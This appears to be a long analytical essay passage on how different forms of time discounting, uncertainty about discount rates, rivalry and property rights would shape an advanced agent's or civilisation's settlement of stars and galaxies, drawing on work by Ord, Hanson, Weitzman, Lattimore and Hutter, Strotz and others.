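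Only an extraordinarily patient agent would wait, even for the full gain. According to Ord, distances between galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. The background temperature halves each time, so stored energy gains value at about six parts in 100 billion a year. Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent's discount rate is lower than that. An agent with a rate of one in a billion a year would cross to other galaxies but begin using each one on arrival. At a 1% rate, the discount weight after 1.4 trillion years is about 10^(−6,000,000,000), and multiplying it by 10^30 makes no practical difference.

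*That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests that an advanced civilisation might avoid much of the effect of discounting by pausing its minds or slowing them down. If it discounts only the time it experiences, a trillion-year sleep would barely reduce the value it places on what comes afterwards. It could also sleep through a voyage to another galaxy, so it can plan over cosmic timescales as a patient agent would.

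The thermodynamics may also be wrong. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation can put the disorder from its computations into ordinary matter instead of the background radiation. If it controls two bodies at different temperatures, an engine running on the heat that flows between them can power the erasure of bits and move the disorder into the colder body. The two bodies determine how many bits it can erase before their temperatures become equal, and the temperature of outer space doesn't affect that number. Today's universe is full of matter with such differences left to exploit, so a civilisation can compute now without losing anything later.

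Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Even then, they aren't sure waiting would still help in a more realistic model of the universe. But they think the cooling background strengthens the reason to claim territory. Matter that is useless on its own can trap background radiation, and as space outside cools, the civilisation can exploit the temperature difference between the two.

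If they are right, patience is still a reason to claim resources early, but no longer a reason to leave them unused. A patient agent and an impatient one might then both start using a star as soon as they reached it. They would differ in how fast they used it and whether they went on to the distant ones.

### Which targets lose out

A more impatient agent doesn't send more probes to nearby stars. With half-light-speed probes and the costs assumed earlier, the launch reach is about 1,380 light-years at a 1% discount rate and 127 light-years at 10%. After allowing for the thinness of the Milky Way's disc, about 28 million stars lie within the longer distance and about 34,000 within the shorter one. The agent with the 1% rate also wants those 34,000 stars, and it values each of them more. One or two probes are enough to claim a star, so the more impatient agent has no reason to redirect probes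 from distant stars to nearby ones, unless rivals might get there first.

The claim that discounting redirects effort is partly right. An impatient agent will accept more risk and slower ships to start early, and it would rather use up its home star in decades than over billions of years. But it never builds the probes that would have gone to remote stars, at least at home, and it leaves any farther expansion to the colonies.

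## Do other kinds of discounting give the same answer?

Under a constant discount rate, the more impatient an agent is, the sooner it gives up on remote targets. Under other kinds of discounting, this can fail to hold. Suppose an agent gives a good t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), with k at 100% a year. It values a good due next year half as much as the same good today, and a good due in a century about 1% as much. On any human timescale it is far more impatient than an agent with a constant rate of 1%, whose weight after a century is 37%. But for goods more than about 650 years away, the first agent's weight is the higher of the two. At 10,000 years it is about 10^−4, compared with about 4 × 10^−44 for the second agent.

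The first agent discounts hyperbolically, which means steeply at first and more gently later. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) note that economists often use this form, and that some experimental studies use it to explain why people abandon their plans.

### The pull of the farthest stars

A steady income has no finite present value under hyperbolic discounting, because the sum of the weights grows without limit, although very slowly. It is simpler here to treat each star as a one-off gain on arrival. In uniform space a settlement front takes in new stars in proportion to t², so the value of everything it settles is proportional to

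∫ t² × w(t) dt

where w(t) is the discount weight. With a constant rate this total is finite. With w(t) = 1/(1 + kt), the product t² × w(t) approaches t/k, which rises forever, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the total.

If the front moves at light speed through the local density of stars, an agent with a constant 1% rate values all the stars it will ever settle at about 100,000 home stars. The hyperbolic agent passes that total around year 2,000. (Allowing for the thinness of the Milky Way's disc, it passes the 1% agent's slightly smaller total around year 2,700.)

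After that, only the edge of the reachable universe limits how much the hyperbolic agent has to gain. Suppose 20 billion galaxies lie within reach, each with 100 billion stars, and distances between galaxies double every 12 billion years. The stars settled by a front moving at nearly light speed are worth about as much to this agent as 100 billion home stars. The Milky Way contributes only about 4 million of that total, and half of it comes from stars more than about 10 billion light-years away.

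Making the agent more impatient in the short run hardly changes this pattern. Over long waits the weight is close to 1/(kt), so a tenfold increase in k makes the Milky Way and the farthest galaxies each worth about a tenth as much.

A hyperbolic discounter would also launch a single probe to a star if the star's discounted value, B/(1 + kD/v), is greater than the probe's value, C. Here D is the distance, v is the probe's speed and k sets how steeply the agent discounts. The maximum distance is then (v/k) × (B/C − 1). If the star is worth a trillion times the probe, the probe travels at half light speed and k is 1 per year, that is 500 billion light-years, about 30 times the distance to the edge of the reachable universe. This agent would therefore send probes to any galaxy they could reach, whereas an agent with a constant discount rate above about 0.001% a year would not send one even to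 Andromeda.

A power-law weight, w(t) = (1 + kt)^(−β), can fall fast enough to keep the total value of settlement finite. Lattimore and Hutter suggest an exponent β slightly above 1 as a substitute for hyperbolic discounting, because it gives a steady income a finite value. Settlement in uniform space requires β greater than 3, because t² × w(t) behaves like t^(2−β) at large t and its integral is otherwise infinite. If each star yields a permanent income instead of a single gain, β must exceed 4.

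Even with an exponent of 4, the value has a long tail. With k at 1% and one-off gains, the front reaches half of the value by year 385, not much later than year 267 under a constant 1% rate. But it doesn't reach 95% until year 5,800, compared with year 630 under the constant rate.

### Cut-offs

An agent might also value everything equally up to some date and nothing afterwards. If the cut-off is T years away and the front moves at speed v, the agent cares only about stars within a distance vT, and a star farther away isn't worth a probe however large the prize. With a cut-off of 100 years, about 16,800 stars are within that distance if the front moves at light speed, and about 2,100 if it moves at half light speed.

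Settlement stops there only if the cut-off is a fixed date. If the agent cares only about events before a set year, such as 2200, its colonies have less reason to expand as that year approaches, and the front halts at vT. If the agent always looks 100 years ahead, so does each colony. A ten-year hop is then worthwhile wherever the colony is, and settlement continues. The founder gives no weight to hops made more than 100 years ahead, so it has no reason to order or forbid them.

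The table compares the four kinds of discounting for a front moving at light speed, with one-off gains. Every row except the hyperbolic one assumes uniform local density.

| Discounting | Weight at 10 years | Weight at 1,000 years | Weight at 1 million years | Half of settled value lies within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1% | 0.90 | 0.000045 | about 10^−4,343 | 267 light-years |
| Hyperbolic, k = 100% | 0.09 | 0.001 | 10^−6 | about 10 billion light-years |
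| Power law, k = 1%, β = 4 | 0.68 | 0.000068 | 10^−16 | 385 light-years |
| Cut-off at 100 years | 1 | 0 | 0 | 79 light-years |

The agent that is most impatient over the first ten years has by far the most distant interests.

### Not knowing the rate

A declining rate can also come from uncertainty. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considers an investor who must decide now, before learning which interest rate will apply in the distant future. If the rate is r₁ with probability p₁ and r₂ with probability p₂, a unit in year t has an expected present value of

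p₁e^(−r₁t) + p₂e^(−r₂t)

So the investor should average the discount weights, not the rates. The difference between the two methods is small for goods due soon but grows with the delay. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average rate is 4%, but averaging the weights gives an effective rate of 3.96% for a good due in one year, 1.69% for one due in 100 years and 1.17% for one due in 400 years. Britain and France already use declining rates, and *Declining Discount Rates* (Cropper, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) asks whether the US government should do the same.

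In Weitzman's proof, the effective discount rate at time t is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. A higher rate has a smaller discount factor, so its weight relative to the lowest rate's shrinks in proportion to e^(−(difference in rates) × t). As t grows, the effective rate therefore approaches the lowest possible rate, however improbable that rate was at the start.

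If an agent is unsure which discount rate is right, the lowest rate it considers possible comes to dominate the average discount weight, and this happens early compared with the time settlement takes. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% chance that the right rate is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is 0.001% a year. After about 460 years, the lower rate accounts for most of the average weight. After 100,000 years, the average weight is about 0.004, while the 1% rate on its own would give about 10^−434.

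Economists disagree about the rate by more than a factor of two. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, asked 2,160 of them for their opinion. Their answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3%, and roughly followed a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that starts at zero. A formula in Weitzman (2009), *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting*, makes it easy to calculate the average weight. Without its adjustment for risk aversion, a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ give

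w(t) = (1 + σ²t/μ)^(−(μ/σ)²)

For μ = 4% and σ = 3%, the discount factor after t years is (1 + 0.0225t)^(−1.78). The effective yearly rate starts at 4%, then falls to 1.2% after a century and to 0.17% after a thousand years.

The exponent of 1.78 is well below 3, so in uniform space the value of settlement would keep growing with distance. In the real universe, the empty space between galaxies slows this growth. Under the same assumptions about galaxies as before, a rough calculation puts the value of the Milky Way at between one and two million home stars, and that of all the other reachable galaxies together at about the same. At a constant rate of 4%, the whole project would be worth only about 1,600 home stars, with nearly all of that value coming from within 160 light-years.

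The result is sensitive to the spread of opinion. For a mean of 4%, the exponent exceeds 3 only if the standard deviation is below about 2.3%. With a standard deviation of 2%, the formula gives exactly the fourth-power law in the table, and the settled stars are worth about 16,800 home stars. Risk aversion lowers the exponent. In the 2009 paper, Weitzman gives extra weight to futures in which capital earns little, because people in them are poor and an extra unit is worth more to them. With a mean rate of 6%, a standard deviation of 3% and his preferred level of risk aversion, the weight becomes 1/(1 + 0.015t), which is pure hyperbolic discounting. He describes the model as a "fable or parable" and not as a guide to policy.

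The survey may overstate the uncertainty. If all 2,160 economists were estimating one true rate, their average would be much more accurate than any single answer, and the effective rate would decline far more slowly. If they disagreed about ethics, pooling their answers would not resolve the disagreement. More fundamentally, Gollier (2016) argues in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that no social preference of the standard kind, based on discounted expected utility, supports Weitzman's rule in general. These doubts concern how to derive a declining rate from uncertain returns. An agent that is unsure about the yearly risk of extinction still has to average over the possible risks, and the lowest one still determines how it discounts the distant future.

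### Mixed motives

The same arithmetic applies to a group whose members differ in patience. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) used survey data on the time and risk preferences of 79,273 people in 76 countries to calculate the damage from emitting a tonne of carbon. The damage came to $5.40 when they averaged everyone's preferences first, and to $30.50, about 5.6 times as much, when they calculated the damage for each person and then averaged the results. The patient minority accounted for most of the difference, because the impatient majority gave later damage almost no weight. The ratio ranged from 2.7 to 195, depending on the assumptions.

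For space the ratio can be enormously larger, and one agent with two motives is enough to produce it. Suppose an agent mostly discounts at 1% but also has a small undiscounted concern, to which it gives one billionth of the weight. The discounted concern values all future settlement at about 100,000 home stars. With 2 × 10^21 stars in reach, the undiscounted concern contributes about 2 trillion. So the agent's interest in space comes almost entirely from one billionth of its motivation. To match the discounted concern, the undiscounted one would need a weight of only about 5 × 10^−17. (This ignores the fuel that stars burn before settlers arrive.)

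The agent's ordinary behaviour would not reveal its tiny undiscounted concern. That concern raises the total weight the agent gives a reward by about one part in a billion if the reward is ten years away, and by only about 0.002% if it is 1,000 years away. Anyone who watched the agent choose between rewards over decades would correctly conclude that it discounts at about 1%, but would be wrong about what it wants from other galaxies.

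An agent that adds up its motives might sacrifice almost everything at home for the distant stars. People don't seem to behave like that, and an agent could instead give each motive a share of its resources. Even if the undiscounted motive got only a billionth of the output of a solar-collector swarm like Armstrong and Sandberg's, that would power about 2,000 pairs of fission probes a year, enough to reach 116 million galaxies with launches spread over about 60,000 years. Without discounting, that delay loses almost none of the galaxies' value.

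Uncertainty about one's own patience has the same effect as mixed motives. Weitzman's *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* considers an uncertain rate of pure time preference, r, with a tiny probability of being close to zero. The expected present value of climate damage then approaches infinity. The value of settlement is even more sensitive to low rates, because in uniform space the total for one-off gains is proportional to 1/r³. Unless the probability density falls very quickly as r approaches zero, only the edge of the reachable universe keeps the average over possible rates finite.

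So a constant discount rate of 1% restricts an agent to its own neighbourhood only if the rate applies to everything the agent values. A designer would have to be sure that the agent had no undiscounted concerns, and a civilisation describing itself would have to be sure that it had none.

### Why plans reverse

An agent that discounts non-exponentially may refuse to carry out its own plans. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagines a person who draws up the best possible spending plan and later reconsiders it. Even if nothing unexpected has happened and the person's tastes are the same, the relative weights on goods at different dates can shift as those dates approach, so the old plan may no longer be best.

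Only a constant discount rate avoids this change of plan. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 does so according to the relative weight of those two years. They will stick to the plan in 1957 only if that relative weight has not changed. For this to hold for every pair of years, the weight must fall by the same fraction each year, which is exponential discounting.

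Suppose the hyperbolic agent with k at 100% has fuel that it can either burn at home in year 1,000 for one unit of value or use that year to launch a ship that reaches a star a century later and yields ten units. Today the launch is worth about nine times as much as burning the fuel, because the agent discounts years 1,000 and 1,100 almost equally. In year 1,000, burning the fuel is worth one unit, while the star's ten units, still a century away, are worth only 10/101, or about a tenth of a unit. The agent starts to prefer burning the fuel about ten years before the planned launch, and in year 1,000 it does so.

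A reversal of this kind wouldn't stop settlement if probes take as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate. A star worth a trillion times as much as the probe passes the test today, next year and in year 1,000. The agent abandons its plans when the later reward is only moderately larger than the immediate one, which is typical of decisions about saving. For example, today it would like future generations to conserve the Sun's fuel, but each generation would rather use it quickly.

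A moving cut-off can make an agent postpone a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the reward for stopping grows a little with every step. An agent that looks only two steps ahead always plans to stop at the next step, where the reward is larger. When it gets there, it makes the same plan again, so it never collects anything. An agent with a constant discount rate waits for a limited time and then takes the reward.

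Something similar could happen as ships improve. Suppose available speeds grow by 2% a year and an agent with one large launch to make cares only about stars it reaches within the next 100 years. If it leaves after s years, the distance it can cover by the cut-off is proportional to e^(0.02s) × (100 − s), which is greatest at s = 50. So the agent plans to leave in 50 years, but a decade later it still plans to wait another 50. The delay ends only when speeds get close to the speed of light and can no longer grow by 2% a year. If the cut-off were a fixed date 100 years from now, the agent would leave in year 50. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which studies how an agent should choose a sequence of actions, adopts a fixed lifetime to keep its agents' plans consistent.

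### Binding a future self

Strotz describes two ways to deal with what he calls the "intertemporal tussle". One is precommitment, in which people restrict their future choices. His epigraph gives an example from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and ignore him if he begs for release. The other is consistent planning, in which people who can't bind themselves choose the best plan they will actually follow.

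Consistent planning can make an agent much more short-sighted. Strotz models a person who spends down a fixed stock, and concludes that the consistent planner should act as if discounting at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which the true weight is falling at the present moment. For the hyperbolic agent with k at 100%, that rate is 100% a year, which makes all the stars together worth no more than about a tenth of the home star. An agent with the same weights that can bind itself values them at about 100 billion home stars.

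But Strotz's conclusion depends on the person being able to draw on the stock at any time, so it doesn't carry over to every decision about space. A probe launched toward another galaxy can't be recalled, so launching it is a precommitment. A hyperbolic agent can act on its current concern for remote galaxies by launching now. It has less control over what the colonies do when they arrive, unless it also fixes their goals.

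Lattimore and Hutter let an agent use a different set of discount weights at each age, and prove that its plans are consistent if and only if each later set is a multiple of the first over the dates that remain. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change any choice. An agent can therefore have a fixed goal with any pattern of weights, including a hyperbolic one, as long as it attaches the weights to calendar dates and doesn't restart the curve as it ages.

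An agent that could rewrite its own goal would have reason to fix today's weights in this way, because by today's standards its later changes of mind are mistakes. In the fuel example, the bound agent still compares 1/1,001 with 10/1,101 when year 1,000 arrives, and launches the ship. It also becomes more patient with age, because its effective yearly rate in year t is k/(1 + kt), which is about 0.1% after a thousand years and one in a million after a million years. An agent with a constant 1% rate and a one-billionth undiscounted concern would change in the same way. After about 2,070 years, the fixed weight on the discounted concern would fall below one billionth, and the undiscounted concern would determine its decisions at home as well.

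In *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz defended exponential discounting as the only consistent kind and objected to building an AI that lacked it. One commenter replied that the consistency proof applies only to agents whose design forces them to measure every delay from the present moment. An agent able to remove that constraint could weight dates by a fixed schedule and still be consistent.

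If an agent cannot bind its future selves, Lattimore and Hutter suggest that it treat them as opponents in a game. In one of their examples, an agent can take a reward worth 8 to it now or continue in the hope of rewards worth 9. It foresees that its next self will prefer an earlier prize, which would leave the present self with only 5, so it takes the 8. They prove that such a game always has at least one set of strategies that no later self would want to break, but there may be several, with different results. They see this as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

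### Whose years?

Nearly all the rates so far are per calendar year, but a mind on fast hardware could discount by the time it experiences, as PhilGoetz assumed. If it runs a thousand times faster, a rate of 1% per subjective year becomes 1,000% per calendar year. With a star worth a trillion times the probe, the launch reach is then about 1.4 light-years at half light speed, a third of the distance to the nearest star, and 2.8 light-years at light speed.

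At these odds, a trip to Proxima Centauri at half light speed is still worthwhile up to a speed-up of about 330. Beyond that, a mind that looks only slightly impatient by its own clock won't make the trip. Colonies can't help in that case, because the first one is never founded.

It isn't obvious that a faster mind should discount this way. An agent's natural discount rate may depend more on how long it expects to survive and how far ahead it can predict than on how many thoughts it has in a year. A mind that thinks a million times faster might also live a million times as many subjective years, in which case a century of waiting would take up the same share of its life as it would for a slower mind. And if its goal concerns the number of flourishing cities in the universe, it isn't clear why thinking faster should make it care less about later cities.

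An agent that discounts by subjective time could sleep through the voyage, as *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests, but it wouldn't need to hibernate completely. At a discount rate of 1% per subjective year, a prize worth 10^24 times the resources spent to claim it justifies a wait of up to about 5,500 subjective years. Andromeda is five million calendar years away at half light speed, so the trip would be worthwhile if the agent ran at about 1/900 of human speed.

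Pausing works only if the agent loses nothing important in the meantime. If the Sun's light goes to waste while everyone sleeps, the agent gives up 20 years of it to skip a 20-year voyage, which is trivial compared with the billions of years of sunlight that remain. Starlight that automatic collectors can store isn't lost. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, an advanced civilisation that has already learned most of what it can from the present universe would also miss little by sleeping.

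Disagreement is a greater obstacle. The same paper notes that a civilisation needs considerable coordination to overcome differences in its members' time preferences. If one member in a billion refused to sleep, and their descendants multiplied by 2% a year, those awake would equal the sleepers in number after about 1,040 years and would have had the use of everything the sleepers left behind.

### Growing inward instead

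Jacob Cannell, who has written on LessWrong about minds that run much faster than ours, argues that even patient minds of this kind would have little reason to expand into space, because better computers would be a better investment. A voyage is risky and takes a lot of resources, and it might take hundreds or thousands of years to double a population. Better computers could double the number of minds at home in far less time, with a tiny fraction of the resources. He thinks space travel makes sense only once progress like Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, has completely ended.

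Cannell adds that the ship might be lost, or might find its destination occupied. A critic replied that the second danger undermines his case, because if fast minds generally find expansion a poor investment, their rivals will stay at home too and the destination will be empty. Another critic asked why the speed of light should be a firm limit when limits on the size of computers are not.

Cannell's case is stronger for an agent that wants to stay in contact with its colonies. If the agent thinks a thousand times faster, the 8.4 years it takes to send a question to Proxima Centauri and get an answer would feel like 8,400 years. Colonies would drift apart in culture and knowledge, and no single mind could usefully span two stars.

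The comparison of returns is less convincing. With continuous compounding, computing power that doubles every two years grows by about 35% a year. If a star is worth a trillion times as much as the probe, a ten-year trip beats any investment at home that returns less than 276% a year. To match that, home computers would have to double in power every three months until the probe arrived, which is much faster than Moore's law.

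Fast minds might achieve that by doing research a thousand times faster. If computing power doubled every two subjective years, it would double every 18 hours by the calendar. But then progress at home would soon run out. Sixty doublings, which improve computers by a factor of about 10^18, would take 44 days. By then, a probe that left at half light speed on the first day would have travelled only about 22 light-days. The improved computers would also make every other star more valuable by the same factor, since colonists could build them there too.

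## Would patient rivals or buyers claim the stars anyway?

An agent that stays at home to improve its computers leaves the stars for others to claim. So if an impatient agent has neighbours, its own impatience may not determine what happens to distant resources. The neighbours might reach those resources first, buy the agent's claims, or alarm it into claiming space before they do.

### The race at the frontier

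In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson models a wave of settlement in which nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so each belongs to whoever lands first. Every colony chooses how long to grow before launching probes, which he calls seeds. It also chooses how far and how fast they fly, and how well to harden them against dust and other hazards. The average number of seeds that survive the trip is

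R ÷ (C × A)

where R is the colony's resources at launch after fixed costs, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. Waiting raises R but loses time. Hardening the seeds lowers A but raises C.

The front moves at the highest average speed at which each colony still replaces itself. If colonies at the edge averaged two surviving seeds each, some could launch a little earlier, accept fewer survivors and pull ahead without dying out. Eventually only their descendants would be at the edge. The shift to earlier launches stops when each colony averages one surviving seed, however many it launches.

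Colonies would also pay a lot for sturdier seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant and one seed in a trillion survives, seeds twice as hardy need only a million launches per survivor. Doubling their hardiness again cuts the number to a thousand.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonies use whatever supports rapid growth and then send seeds onward. Collecting most of a star's light may take too long to be worthwhile, and colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up, so the first wave reaches the stars but may leave most of the stars' energy unused. Slower settlers with other goals could follow and use what remains, but at 79% of the first wave's speed they would reach only about half the volume.

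### Does the race favour patience?

Hanson finds that frontier colonists have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep up with the colonization wave. A gain a million years from now counts in full if it arrives at the front of the wave. But his equations imply that delaying a gain at a fixed place reduces its value at the rate the colony was growing when it launched. If that rate was 5% a year, landing at the same star a year later reduces the landing's value to the colony by about 5%. So the race rewards keeping up with the front, which is different from having a low discount rate per calendar year.

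In Hanson's model, if the risk per light-year is constant, the fastest lineages wait to launch until growth at home starts to slow. A colony that launches while its resources are still growing rapidly gets a head start, but that doesn't make up for the extra seeds it could have sent by waiting.

Biological evolution hasn't made people perfectly patient. Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, calculates that if human time preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, the long-term real interest rate should be ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a good's weight halves each generation. Hanson points out in the blog post *Long Views Are Competitive* that each child shares only half of a parent's genes and so gets half as much of the parent's attention. Self-replicating probes that pass on their entire goal would lack that reason for impatience.

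Hanson predicts in the same post that our descendants will take much longer views. He adds that a longer view makes competition harder to ignore, because a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals can probably survive another year but is less likely to survive for decades.

Still, agents who discount the future steeply may never begin such long projects, as *That is not dead which can eternal lie* suggests. The same selection could happen again at the edge of the galaxy, where colonies with ordinary discount rates would stop. If their discount rates vary, one colony willing to wait five million years is enough to reach Andromeda, and everyone who lives there afterwards descends from it.

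These forms of selection need a great deal of time, and colonies whose goals differ or change and that are free to pursue them. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) analyzes our descendants a million years from now and gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of them well. An agent with a 1% discount rate gives that period almost no weight. Selection may determine who holds the remote stars by then, but it gives the founder no new reason to want them.

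### Racing now and using the stars later

A settler that wants flourishing cities does not have to lose to one that wants only to expand. It can race just as hard until no unclaimed stars remain within reach, then start building cities on the territory it holds. Its probes must carry instructions for the later stage, but they already need to carry a vast amount of technical knowledge, so the extra load may be tiny. If it slowed them by one part in a trillion, a rival would be only a hundredth of a light-year ahead after ten billion light-years. The expansion of the universe would end the race before such a small difference mattered much.

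Holding a star in reserve requires patience, since an agent with a 1% annual discount rate would lose nearly all of the star's value by waiting 1,000 years to use it. But if probes take as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, a colony can launch them to race for other stars and still use nearly all of its own star's output immediately.

Competition could make the race much more expensive. Suppose a colony must spend a fraction f of its star's value to keep up, and gains one new star of equal value after τ years. The earlier test for a hop then becomes

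r < ln(1/f) ÷ τ

For a ten-year hop, the highest discount rate at which an agent would keep racing is about 6.9% a year if f is 50%, 1.1% if f is 90%, and 0.1% if f is 99%. If the race consumed the whole star, no agent with a positive discount rate would join it just to use the next star. Racing first and consuming later therefore fails for impatient agents only when rivals push the resources spent on the race close to the value of the prize.

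They might. The forum post *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* describes probes that could gather matter and copy themselves without stopping. The fastest would reach new material first and push much of it backwards to gain speed, making it harder for later arrivals to use. The author fears that such probes could burn most of the reachable resources as fuel. One commenter doubted that the last bit of speed would be worth the energy. Going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy and saves only nine years over 1,000 light-years, though that is enough to win if the first to arrive takes everything.

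A rival raises the value of speed most for a patient agent. In the earlier choice between half and 90% of light speed for a star 100 light-years away, the slower probe would gain nothing if a rival arrived between the two dates. The extra speed would then secure the star rather than just reach it sooner. At a discount rate of 0.1%, that makes the extra speed about 12 times as valuable as it would be without a rival, and at 1%, 1.7 times as valuable. At 10% the rival makes almost no difference, because the slower probe was nearly worthless anyway.

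### Selling the distant stars

If someone enforces property rights, an impatient owner can sell claims it doesn't want to wait for. Suppose an owner with a 5% discount rate holds the claim to a sunlike star that will start yielding in 200 years. The claim is worth about eight hours of the Sun's current output to this owner, but about 819 years of that output to a neighbour with a 0.1% rate. If the claim sells for one year's output, the seller receives roughly 1,100 times what it was worth to them, and the buyer gets something they value at about 819 times the price.

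The same reasoning applies to the Sun itself. Suppose the two agents each own half of its output forever, can trade sunlight due at any date, and can't store it. At competitive prices, the impatient agent buys all the light until some date T, and the patient one gets everything afterwards. While the impatient agent is the user, the price of later light falls by 5% a year; after T it falls by 0.1% a year. The agents started with equal wealth, so the light before T must cost as much in total as the light after it:

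(1 − e^(−0.05T)) ÷ 0.05 = e^(−0.05T) ÷ 0.001

T is then about 79 years. Each agent nearly doubles the present value of what it had, measured at its own discount rate. The impatient agent goes from 10 to 19.6 years of the Sun's output, and the patient one from 500 to 924. If the impatient agent also owns the distant star and sells it in the same market, it can buy the Sun's entire output until about year 99.

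Enforcing the agreement is the difficult part, because once its years of sunlight are over, the impatient agent has nothing left to sell and a strong reason to break the deal. The buyer must also expect to keep a claim that yields nothing for two centuries. If it faces a 1% yearly chance of losing the claim, the star is worth only about ten years of the Sun's present output to it, though that still leaves plenty of room for a bargain.

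Trade in unsettled stars requires property rights over them, which are absent from Hanson's race. If anyone can take an empty system, a patient neighbour has no reason to pay for it, though it might pay for fuel, launch sites, or a promise not to interfere. Even with secure claims, the seller's price depends on how many patient buyers there are. A lone buyer could offer just over eight hours of sunlight for the star, and the seller would gain by accepting.

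### Who ends up owning the capital

The impatient agent in this example sells its entire future. Ramsey expected something similar in the 1928 paper that gave economists their discounting formula. He thought society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for an economy in a steady state. The most patient household owns all the capital, and everyone else lives on wages. A household has reason to save when the return on capital is higher than its own discount rate, and to run down its savings when it is lower. As capital accumulates, each extra unit yields less, so the return falls until it equals the most patient household's discount rate. At that return, no other household wants to keep any capital. According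 to Hayashi (2020), this happens regardless of how much households earn or how much capital they start with.

Becker's proof doesn't show that an economy will reach this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, prove that in a continuous-time model it will, with the most patient household owning all the capital after some finite time. They assume a fixed number of households that live forever, foresee prices perfectly, and discount at constant rates, with one household more patient than all the others. They also assume diminishing returns to capital and rule out borrowing. The households treat prices as given, which is implausible for a household that owns all the capital.

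The result can fail if the model divides time into separate periods. Mitra and Sorger describe examples in which impatient households never run their capital down permanently, and another in which even the most patient household's capital keeps returning to zero. They don't claim that either treatment of time is more realistic in general.

Borrowing makes the outcome harsher for the impatient. *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* explains that households in the standard model can't borrow against their future wages, so the impatient always keep that income. Selling a claim to a distant star resembles such borrowing, because it exchanges later income for resources now. Mitra and Sorger cite Truman Bewley's 1982 proof that with complete markets, where households can make such exchanges freely, all but the most patient eventually consume nothing, which is also how the trade in sunlight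 ends.

New arrivals can prevent the most patient agents from owning everything. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy where new agents keep arriving without capital and existing members don't plan for them. Less patient agents may then hold some of the capital permanently. Where the most patient would otherwise own all the capital, public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can also widen ownership. A settlement that keeps founding independent colonies resembles this economy more than Becker's fixed set of households, so less patient owners could keep some distant stars.

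### Claiming space to keep rivals out

An agent might claim a star it does not want to use, to stop a rival from using it as a base. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* argues that a civilisation can claim a larger volume the earlier it launches, so early civilisations have a far better chance of pre-empting later ones. An impatient agent would care about the danger from a rival only if it were fairly close in time.

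Suppose rivals leave the solar system today at half light speed for a star ten light-years away. They take 20 years to arrive and 31 to build a solar-collector swarm, and their attack takes another 20 years to reach the Sun. If the attack would certainly deprive the agent of the Sun in year 71, preventing it is worth about seven months of the Sun's output at a 5% discount rate, and three days' output at 10%. Even if the chance were one in a million, the agent with the 10% rate would use up to a quarter of a second of the Sun's output to prevent it. That much energy would launch about 50,000 pairs of fission probes at half light speed.

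The danger would more likely be destruction than conquest. Hanson assumes that even moderately developed colonies can defend themselves with far fewer resources than invaders need to attack, but thinks attackers might have the resources for weapons that destroy colonies from a distance. If such weapons don't work either, an agent has little reason to fear whoever holds the neighbouring stars.

Fear of rivals doesn't extend an impatient agent's launch reach. A probe takes D/v years to reach a star D light-years away, and an attack from there at the same speed takes at least as long to come back. With what the agent wants to protect worth V and the probe costing C, the greatest distance at which a defensive claim pays is

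(v ÷ 2r) × ln(V/C)

At half light speed, with a 1% discount rate and a V/C of a trillion, an agent would claim stars for defense out to about 690 light-years, half as far as it would send probes to claim stars it wanted to use. Even if an attack at light speed could deprive it of all the stars it would ever settle, together worth 100,000 Suns, it would claim stars for defense only out to about 1,300 light-years.

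Pre-emption matters more to an agent that values nothing outside its home system, because it gives the agent a reason to claim stars it would otherwise ignore. But if a rival wouldn't strike for a million years, stopping it is worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 0.003% a year.

The agent's own colonies might become the rivals it fears. Hanson notes that while the home economy is still growing quickly, later, richer expeditions can overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows, colonists who keep moving outward become harder and harder to catch or threaten. An agent that fears rivals might therefore prefer to stop anyone, including itself, from leaving.

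### One impatient agent with no rivals

Suppose a single impatient agent holds all power. No other lineage can expand faster, nobody can offer it anything for its claims, and it has no rival to forestall. How far it settles then depends on its own preferences. With an ordinary discount rate, it would still fill the Milky Way hop by hop but leave other galaxies empty. A very fast mind that discounted by subjective time might never leave the solar system.

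Hanson describes how a single power could keep expansion slow. A strong central government would give every colonist nearly the same "standard personality", and each colonist would stop neighbours, descendants and its own future selves from departing from it. This would keep expansion slow if the colonists all wanted it slow. The arrangement would have to last, because a few independent colonies with enough of a lead could restart the race.

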